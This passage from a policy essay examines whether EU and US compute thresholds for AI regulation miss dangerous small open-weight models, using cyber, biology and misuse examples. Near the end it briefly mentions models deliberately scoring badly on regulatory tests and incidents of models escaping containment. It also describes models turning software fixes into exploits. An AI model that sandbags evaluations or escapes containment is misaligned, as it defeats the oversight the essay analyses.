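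These models are still large, however. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. They are evidence that the American threshold misses dangerous models, but not that a model small enough to run on a laptop is dangerous.

### Small models and the Mythos flaws

The best-known test of much smaller models came within days of the Mythos announcement. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two of the flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding and showed the relevant code to eight cheap models, six of them open-weight. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gave an attacker complete control of a machine. The other, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler. Fort works for AISLE, which sells AI security tools and would benefit if customers believed that the model matters less than the software around it.

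All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. After a reader's challenge, Fort also gave a group of models the repaired code three times each, to see whether they would recognise it as safe. The table shows the five open models that took all three tests, each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Explained the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised repaired code as safe |
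|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion / 3.6 billion | Yes | No | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion / 32 billion | Yes | No; called the code robust | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion / 5.1 billion | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion / 37 billion | Yes | No | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | Yes | Partly | 0 of 3 |

The smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a thirtieth of the EU's upper threshold, and it runs on a good laptop. It found the real flaw every time, but this is less impressive because it also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would get the same result. Judged on both versions of the code, only gpt-oss-120b has a convincing record among the five models, though three attempts on one piece of code is a small sample.

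*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection. Fort told the models where to look and gave them detailed context, whereas Mythos had to search entire operating systems for the flaws, which is most of the difficulty. Fort accepts that the test does not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw by themselves. When asked how they would attack FreeBSD, most of the models reasoned sensibly, but none proposed the method Mythos had used to get around a limit on the size of its attack, and Fort did not run their alternatives.

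Fort replies that ordinary software can do the searching by breaking up a large program and feeding the pieces to a cheap model. AISLE soon built such a scanner and tested it with six models on known flaws and repaired code. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes some very small open models as "surprisingly good" at this, although the company is again assessing its own product. If the approach works, it also helps attackers, who can tolerate more false alarms than defenders because they need only one lead that works.

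Fort's results also complicate the finding that danger rises with size. In an easier exercise, over 25 models assessed a piece of code that seemed vulnerable but was safe. Gpt-oss-20b got it right, while every version of GPT-4.1 and most of Anthropic's models got it wrong. A criminal may need a model for only one task, and size may be a poor guide to ability at any single task even if it predicts ability well across a broad set of them.

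### Biology and chemistry

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on biology and cyber tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. For an open model, the capability result matters more than the refusal result, since AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse.

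GLM-5.2 scores a few months behind the frontier, but that doesn't show how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon. Answering hard questions about pathogens is very different from growing one. A more direct test would give the same laboratory task to two groups of beginners, one with the model and the other with only a search engine, and compare how far they got. Dombrowski and colleagues' biochemical results have the same limitation, because they measure only the model's own performance.

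The reasons to doubt that laptop-sized chatbots are dangerous are stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Making a biological weapon takes a lot of obscure practical knowledge, and a model with few parameters has little room for obscure facts. Puri points out that someone with an AI-designed virus still needs a laboratory to make it, whereas an exploit needs only a computer. The argument about obscure facts is limited because a user can give the model the scientific papers it lacks, and it doesn't apply to models trained on DNA or protein sequences, for which Executive Order 14110 had a much lower threshold.

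### What an open model adds

California's working group wanted policymakers to judge AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing technology. For a small open model, that depends heavily on the comparison. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal of risk compared with a search engine, but it may add much less compared with a closed model that criminals can already use.

Criminals do use closed models. In July 2026, an expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required too much skill and computing power. Underground markets sold access to versions of the leading models with their restrictions bypassed. If criminals still used only closed models, duties on open models would have little effect on crime.

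By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

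The statement is good evidence that open models are used in real attacks. It doesn't give the models' sizes or separate their share from the resellers', so it can't show how many attacks a duty on open models would have prevented. The NCSC also says that the weaknesses being exploited are not new and that basic good practice would stop nearly everything it has seen. AI therefore adds to the danger mostly by making attacks faster and more numerous. An organisation that got away with a forgotten password for years may now have it stolen within minutes.

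Open models are also cheaper than resold access, and they can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at list prices. Anthropic can close a reseller's account, but Z.ai can't delete the copies of its models that people have already downloaded.

Any estimate of the added risk should also subtract the benefit of small models to defenders. In July, Cisco released two small open-weight models that find where known flaws occur in a company's code. Cisco says they perform about as well as much larger models. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) explains that companies can run them repeatedly at low cost and without sending confidential code to an outside provider. A rule that made small models expensive to release would also affect defensive models like these.

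The marginal-risk standard has a weakness when developers release models every few months. If regulators compare each new open model with the last one, each will add only a little risk and none will seem to need a test, but the total added risk over two years can be large. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any open model could write an exploit.

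### Time to adapt

Another reply to worries about small models is that society has time to prepare, because dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in large closed models. Defenders can use the months before an open model catches up, which AISI calls "preparation time". In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their call to mean that nobody can keep such abilities from malicious actors any longer, which would leave preparation as the main defence.

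Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that by late September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. But David Chismon of the NCSC warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, and that attacks would probably grow. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities surged in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign of "the system working", since it meant that people were fixing the flaws. The NCSC's report of a marked rise followed in November.

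Adaptation has helped, but half a year was not enough to prevent the rise. One reason is that repairing every flaw Mythos found protects only against attacks on those flaws. A model that can turn a published fix into an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, can do the same with next month's fix. Defending against this requires permanently faster delivery of updates to users, and many organisations are slow to install them.

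Some abilities are also much easier to adapt to than others. A software company can repair a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of machines. Puri notes that it may be much easier to design and release a biological weapon than to make and distribute a vaccine. Adapting to fake voices depends on ordinary people learning to distrust a phone call from a relative. Adaptation is therefore a fair reason to leave small models alone in some fields, but a lag of a few months helps little where the defence takes years.

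### Harm from ordinary use

Some of the harm that small models do comes from their mistakes and requires no advanced ability. Suppose an immigration office uses a 4-billion-parameter model to summarise asylum claims and flag the doubtful ones. The model runs on the office's own computers, which protects the applicants' privacy. If the office handles 20,000 claims a year and the model misreads one in fifty, it will misrepresent 400 people a year, some of whom could be sent back to danger. A model trained with a hundred times the compute would probably make fewer mistakes. For harm of this kind, the weaker model can be the more dangerous one, contrary to the presumption behind the thresholds.

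Lowering a compute threshold to cover a small model used by an asylum office would be a clumsy remedy, because a test for help with weapons or hacking would find nothing wrong with the model. The risk depends on what the office uses the model for, how well it does that in the applicants' languages, and whether an official reads the file before deciding. The EU AI Act separately treats systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, whatever their training compute, and an open-source licence does not remove the duties that come with that status. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent, though other state laws may apply. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model is most persuasive in cases like this.

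## Should the thresholds be raised, lowered or replaced?

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what lawmakers want it to do. It has to rise to pick out only the most advanced models, because developers keep training larger ones. If the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for that ability, so one number can't serve both purposes for long. Neither the EU nor California has changed its number so far. Most of the proposed replacements would also miss a dangerous small open model from a small developer.

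### Two aims that pull apart

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, including its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in December 2023. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold that kept pace with those models would rise at the same rate. A threshold tied to a fixed level of ability would fall by two-thirds a year, if the cautious estimate of progress used earlier is right.

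| Date | Threshold that follows the frontier (FLOP) | Threshold that follows a fixed ability (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225 |
| December 2026 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,375 |

If frontier compute grows by a factor g each year and the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor r each year, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of (g × r)^t over t years. The value of g is fairly well established, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6, so most of the uncertainty is in r. With g at 5 and r at 10, Epoch AI's best guess, the ratio would grow by a factor of 125,000 in three years.

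The last figure in the rising column is too high to use as a threshold, because no known model has reached it. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies may have kept larger runs secret, or growth may have slowed. A safer method is to compare the threshold with the largest known run. In December 2023 that was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. To keep the same ratio to Grok 4, the EU threshold would have to rise tenfold, to 10^26.

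The AI Act better fits the aim of finding the most advanced models, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. But some of the dangers lawmakers cite, such as help with a biological weapon, don't become less serious when a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, list the choice between tracking the frontier and tracking a fixed level of ability as an open question for regulators. They advise using compute only to find the frontier, because tracking a fixed ability gets harder as methods improve.

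They also point out that society's adaptation can justify a higher threshold. If defenders have learned to cope with an ability, a model that has it may no longer need special scrutiny. But adaptation can take longer than the few months before open models catch up, as the record on cyberattacks shows.

### Who can change the numbers

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure that changes details of an existing law and fails if Parliament or the Council objects in time. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds this way "when necessary" for them to "reflect the state of the art", and also lets it add benchmarks and other indicators. The lower threshold of 10^23 is even easier to change, because it exists only in the Commission's guidelines.

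Article 51(3) doesn't settle whether the threshold should go up or down. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models pass a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The phrase "state of the art" also supports raising it, at least when read together with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

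Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to spare local firms. Experts including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

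It did keep them separate. When the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus that November, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package did not raise an "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026. The Commission's online edition of the AI Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 51.

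Reports of the Commission's plans are mixed. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But the Commission had not committed to an update by April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In late November 2026, the Commission's page on Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25, three years after negotiators agreed on it.

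California's arrangement is weaker because the state's Department of Technology can recommend changes but only the Legislature can make them. SB 53 requires the department to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The threshold is still 10^26. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour a compute threshold over one based on tests of a model's ability.

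The rules for the review also favor raising the threshold. The department must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier of development, so it will have a reason to recommend a higher number as training runs grow. That instruction would not cover a small model that became dangerous while behind the frontier, even though the Legislature foresaw such a model in finding (n). The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

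### The case for raising the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, so that it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office has limited staff to assess them. Training compute roughly doubles every six months, so each review would have to allow for growth until the next one.

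It is hard to establish how many models are above each threshold, and published totals conflict. One reason is that Epoch AI counts only new training runs, while other counts may include variants built on the same run. Epoch AI's latest full list, from mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that are probably below it but could be above. Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, though Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. Grok 4 is a third model with an estimate above 10^26.

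The forecast numbers are much larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and gives conservative, middle and aggressive scenarios. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts how many models will exceed the EU threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Number of models | Basis |
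|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, and up to 22 more | Epoch AI's count |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | GovAI's forecast |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 3, including Grok 4 | Epoch AI's estimates |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI's forecast |
| 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI's forecast |

The two forecasts are not independent, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. They are also very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' own projection for August 2025 to August 2026 had confidence intervals running from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25. But in all of the forecasts, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models every year.

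The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models. This matters for the burden of the law because a company with four models above the threshold can use one safety framework and one team of testers for all of them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers at a time. In mid-2025 the number was still within that range, as the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers.

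The argument from limited staff is also weaker than it looks. The Act requires developers to evaluate their own models, and the AI Office can choose which evaluations to examine closely. Covering more models would mean more notifications and more disputes about rebuttals. But an agency that can thoroughly assess only 15 models a year doesn't need the law to exempt the other 50, because it can check their paperwork and concentrate on the models that worry it most.

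Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would relieve some developers that are clearly behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, which probably helps explain France's interest in raising it. The higher threshold would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from Llama 3.1 405B and very probably from Kimi K3. This would weaken oversight of open models, because K3's developer would no longer have to assess a successor of the same size before publishing the weights.

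The change would make almost no difference for small open models. A model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP is far below both thresholds, and the Commission could still designate it. A threshold of 10^26 also wouldn't keep the class small for long. Erben and colleagues finished their work around mid-2025 and assumed that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have to be 8 to 11 times higher by December 2026 to keep up with the growth in compute.

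They also assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, and warned that the reverse could force regulators to lower the threshold. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that efficiency grows by a factor of 10 a year, twice the growth in compute, but its range of 2 to 50 means that either could be growing faster. The case for raising the threshold is therefore less secure than when they made it.

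### The case for lowering it

The argument for a lower threshold is based on potential harm. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 warranted testing for dangerous abilities, a model with the same abilities warrants it in 2026, even if it took less compute to train. The exceptions are if society has adapted or the first test found no danger. The case for testing is stronger if the model's weights are open, because nobody can withdraw it later. In cybersecurity, the best open models are now much more capable than 2023 models trained with 10^25 FLOP.

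Cutting the EU threshold to the 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in the falling column would be a poor response to this argument. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it counted above 10^25. Many of the models covered would be old and harmless, such as Falcon 180B from 2023. Erben and colleagues note that a lower threshold might need a cut-off date to exclude them. They would lower it only as a last resort and would rather use other rules to deal with the spread of abilities. In the United States, the state laws on frontier models contain no such rules.

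A lower threshold for open models alone would be more manageable. If the EU set one at 10^24 FLOP, it would cover DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B, on the estimates given earlier. All three are capable models that now have no safety duties unless the Commission designates them. But the threshold would miss Qwen3-4B, at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and gpt-oss-20b, at about 3 × 10^23. To include those two, it would have to fall almost to the floor for general-purpose models, where it would cover nearly every serious language model. A lower threshold could therefore cover mid-sized open models with a tolerable regulatory burden, but it is a bad way to single out the few laptop-sized models that might be dangerous.

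Lower thresholds for particular dangers avoid some of this difficulty. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, and no state law has replaced it. It was workable because regulators could identify these models by their training data, and few developers train them.

There is no equivalent marker for models that can hack. A model learns to exploit software largely by becoming good at programming, a skill most customers want. A lower compute threshold for "cyber models" would cover either only the models that developers label that way, including defensive ones like Cisco's, or every model that writes good code.

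How burdensome the duties are matters as much as where the threshold is set. Applying the full systemic-risk rules to more than 300 models would be hard to justify. Requiring developers to run one automated test on each model and send the result to a regulator would cost far less, and would give governments evidence they now lack about small models. The Commission couldn't create that lighter tier by delegated act under the AI Act, because Article 51(3) only lets it decide which models get the existing duties. A biology threshold would need new legislation too, since models that produce only biological sequences are outside the general-purpose rules.

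### A test for the alternatives

Most proposals to replace a fixed compute threshold are designed to keep up with a moving frontier, but they should also be tested on a harder case. Suppose a company with 20 employees trains a model using 5 × 10^23 FLOP, renting the chips for $350,000 to $850,000, and publishes the weights. The model runs on a good laptop and can turn newly published software fixes into working attacks. No laptop-sized model is known to do this, but the larger GLM-5.3 has done it with Firefox. The table shows how each proposal would treat this model and an identical one from a company that spends billions on AI.

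| Test | Start-up's model | Same model from a large company |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the largest known training run | Missed | Missed |
| General ability at least equal to GPT-4o's | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| General ability at least equal to the current frontier's | Missed | Missed |
| Number of users | Probably missed | Caught only if many people use it through the company's own service |
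| Company's spending on AI | Missed | Caught, if the duties cover all its models |
| Designation | Possibly caught, after release | Possibly caught, after release |

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A threshold set relative to the largest known training run would rise automatically. Erben and colleagues give the example of a tenth of that run's compute, which would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with Grok 4 as the largest. Such a threshold should cover a much steadier number of models than a fixed one. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, 11 notable models a year would use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030, although its other two scenarios give 3 and 56.

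The main practical weakness of a threshold tied to the largest training run is that someone has to know how large that run was. When companies don't disclose it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Companies could also time their announcements to move the threshold. A developer that disclosed a new largest run would raise the threshold for everyone, and might free its own smaller models from duties.

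Erben and colleagues also worry that developers couldn't plan around a moving threshold. This seems a lesser problem, because a threshold tied to the largest training run on record could only rise, unless a regulator corrected an old estimate downwards. A rise could only remove duties from a model that a company was planning.

For the start-up's model, a relative threshold is worse than a fixed one. The model's training compute is a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP and a hundredth of 5 × 10^25, and under a relative threshold it falls further below the line whenever someone trains a larger model. A relative threshold also does not track a fixed level of ability.

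### Scores from benchmarks

Testing models' capabilities directly would avoid the need to estimate them from compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, describes a method that combines a model's scores on several public benchmarks into one number and compares that number with a reference model's.

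The combination relies on principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so much of the table is repetition. The technique weights the benchmarks so that the models' total scores differ as much as possible, and each model's total serves as a measure of its general ability. It can then find a second set of weights for the differences that remain, and so on. In the research that Hobbhahn and colleagues build on, three such totals accounted for 97 per cent of the variation between models.

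With one total, the score of a model is

S = w1 × b1 + w2 × b2 + … + wk × bk

where each b is a benchmark score and each w is its weight. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its S is at least as high as the reference model's. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference and work through an example with over 30 models and four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, hard science questions, mathematics and programming. They leave the real choice of reference model to the regulator.

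In a simplified example with invented scores and equal weights, a reference model that scored 72, 48, 50 and 90 would average 65. A small model that scored 60, 50, 80 and 86 would exceed that with an average of 69, because its strength in mathematics makes up for its weaker general knowledge. Many models would not need the full set of tests, because Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a tiered procedure that clears a model early if it does poorly on individual benchmarks.

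This is the only proposed automatic test that could catch the start-up's model, depending on which reference model is used. If the reference were GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the test would probably catch many models that fit on a gaming card in 2026. But Hobbhahn and colleagues advise updating the benchmarks, thresholds and models every six months, and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the regulator kept moving the reference to the latest frontier model, small models would almost always fall short. Regulators would therefore have to choose whether a capability test follows the frontier or a fixed level of ability, as they do with a compute threshold.

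A high total score on general benchmarks doesn't show that a model can attack a network, and a start-up's model with a mediocre total could be unusually good at hacking. A regulator could use tests of hacking or biology instead, but it would then need a separate threshold for each danger and some evidence of the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

A developer could also avoid duties by training its model to do badly on the chosen tests. This is easier to detect with an open model, since the regulator can download the weights, train the model further and test it again without asking permission. But the regulator can do this only after release, when others have the weights too. To work before release, the rule would have to make every small developer run the tests itself, and the cost would depend heavily on how many developers the tiered procedure spared.

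### Number of users

Some risks depend on how many people use a model. If millions of people rely on a chatbot with a political or ethnic bias, the effect on society can be large even if the model is far from the frontier. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a test based on reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They would have providers above certain levels report their users on websites, in apps and through programming interfaces.

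The AI Act already has a basis for a test that counts users. Under Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The presumption doesn't create duties by itself, but the Commission can cite it when it decides whether to designate a model.

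The developer of an open model often can't say how many people use it. One download may lead to no users or to a service with a million, and people share copies with each other. The download site could report download counts as a rough substitute, but automated systems inflate them.

Even an exact count of users would be little help in judging the danger of the start-up's model. A criminal group needs only one copy, so a model with 50 users could do great harm. The number of users is a much better measure for the harms of ordinary use, such as the mistakes of a cheap model that many public offices install. For those harms, a test based on users would cover small models that fall below every compute threshold, provided the developer or the offices reported them.

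### Rules for companies

Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that develop frontier AI, rather than individual models, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would use a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development to decide which companies the law covers. A company's security, testing and internal use of AI affect the risk from everything it builds, and these don't change each time it releases a model.

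This approach would remove several of the counting problems described earlier. If the same company owns a teacher model and its student, and the law covers everything the company develops, a regulator wouldn't need to decide whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. The approach would also cover large companies' small models, which the state laws leave out. OpenAI, for instance, would have to consider gpt-oss-20b in its safety framework. SB 53's July 2025 draft would have had a similar effect.

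The weakness of a spending threshold is that it is designed to exempt small companies. A threshold of $1 billion a year, as in Anthropic's federal proposal, would be more than a thousand times what the start-up paid to rent chips for its model. Any adjustment that fixed this would remove the protection for small firms that makes the rule attractive.

Supporters of company-based rules can reply that large companies will usually reach a dangerous ability first, so regulating them gives everyone else a warning. Claude Mythos Preview and the open models that followed it fit that pattern. But a warning is useful only if someone has the power to act on it, and a purely company-based law would give the regulator no power over start-ups. Company-based rules would therefore work better alongside a test of models than in place of one.

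### Case by case

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, and Erben and colleagues cite this power as a reason the threshold needn't be perfect. In principle, the Commission could designate the start-up's model, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and excellent hacking ability alone might not be enough.

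It also depends on somebody noticing the model, and the EU has only begun to build that capacity. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to systemic risks has existed only since June 2026. At its second meeting, on 23 November, its members were still deciding the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel has helped draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment, but the Commission was already watching those large companies.

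The Commission has also given low priority to the rules for using the power. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document from February 2026 listed the criteria for designating models among the measures to set aside that year. The Commission can still designate a model under Annex XIII as it stands. But without more detailed criteria, a small developer can't easily predict whether its model will be designated, and the Commission has less to rely on if the developer challenges the decision in court.

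A modest testing programme could make designation more useful for small models. Each month, the AI Office could download the most popular new open models, run a fixed set of hacking and biology tests on them, and open a case when a result stood out. The regulator would pay for the tests, and harmless start-ups would be left alone. Because the tests would come after publication, the office couldn't recall the first dangerous model, but it could warn defenders within weeks and require the developer to assess the next version before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois couldn't require that assessment, because their laws contain no power of designation.
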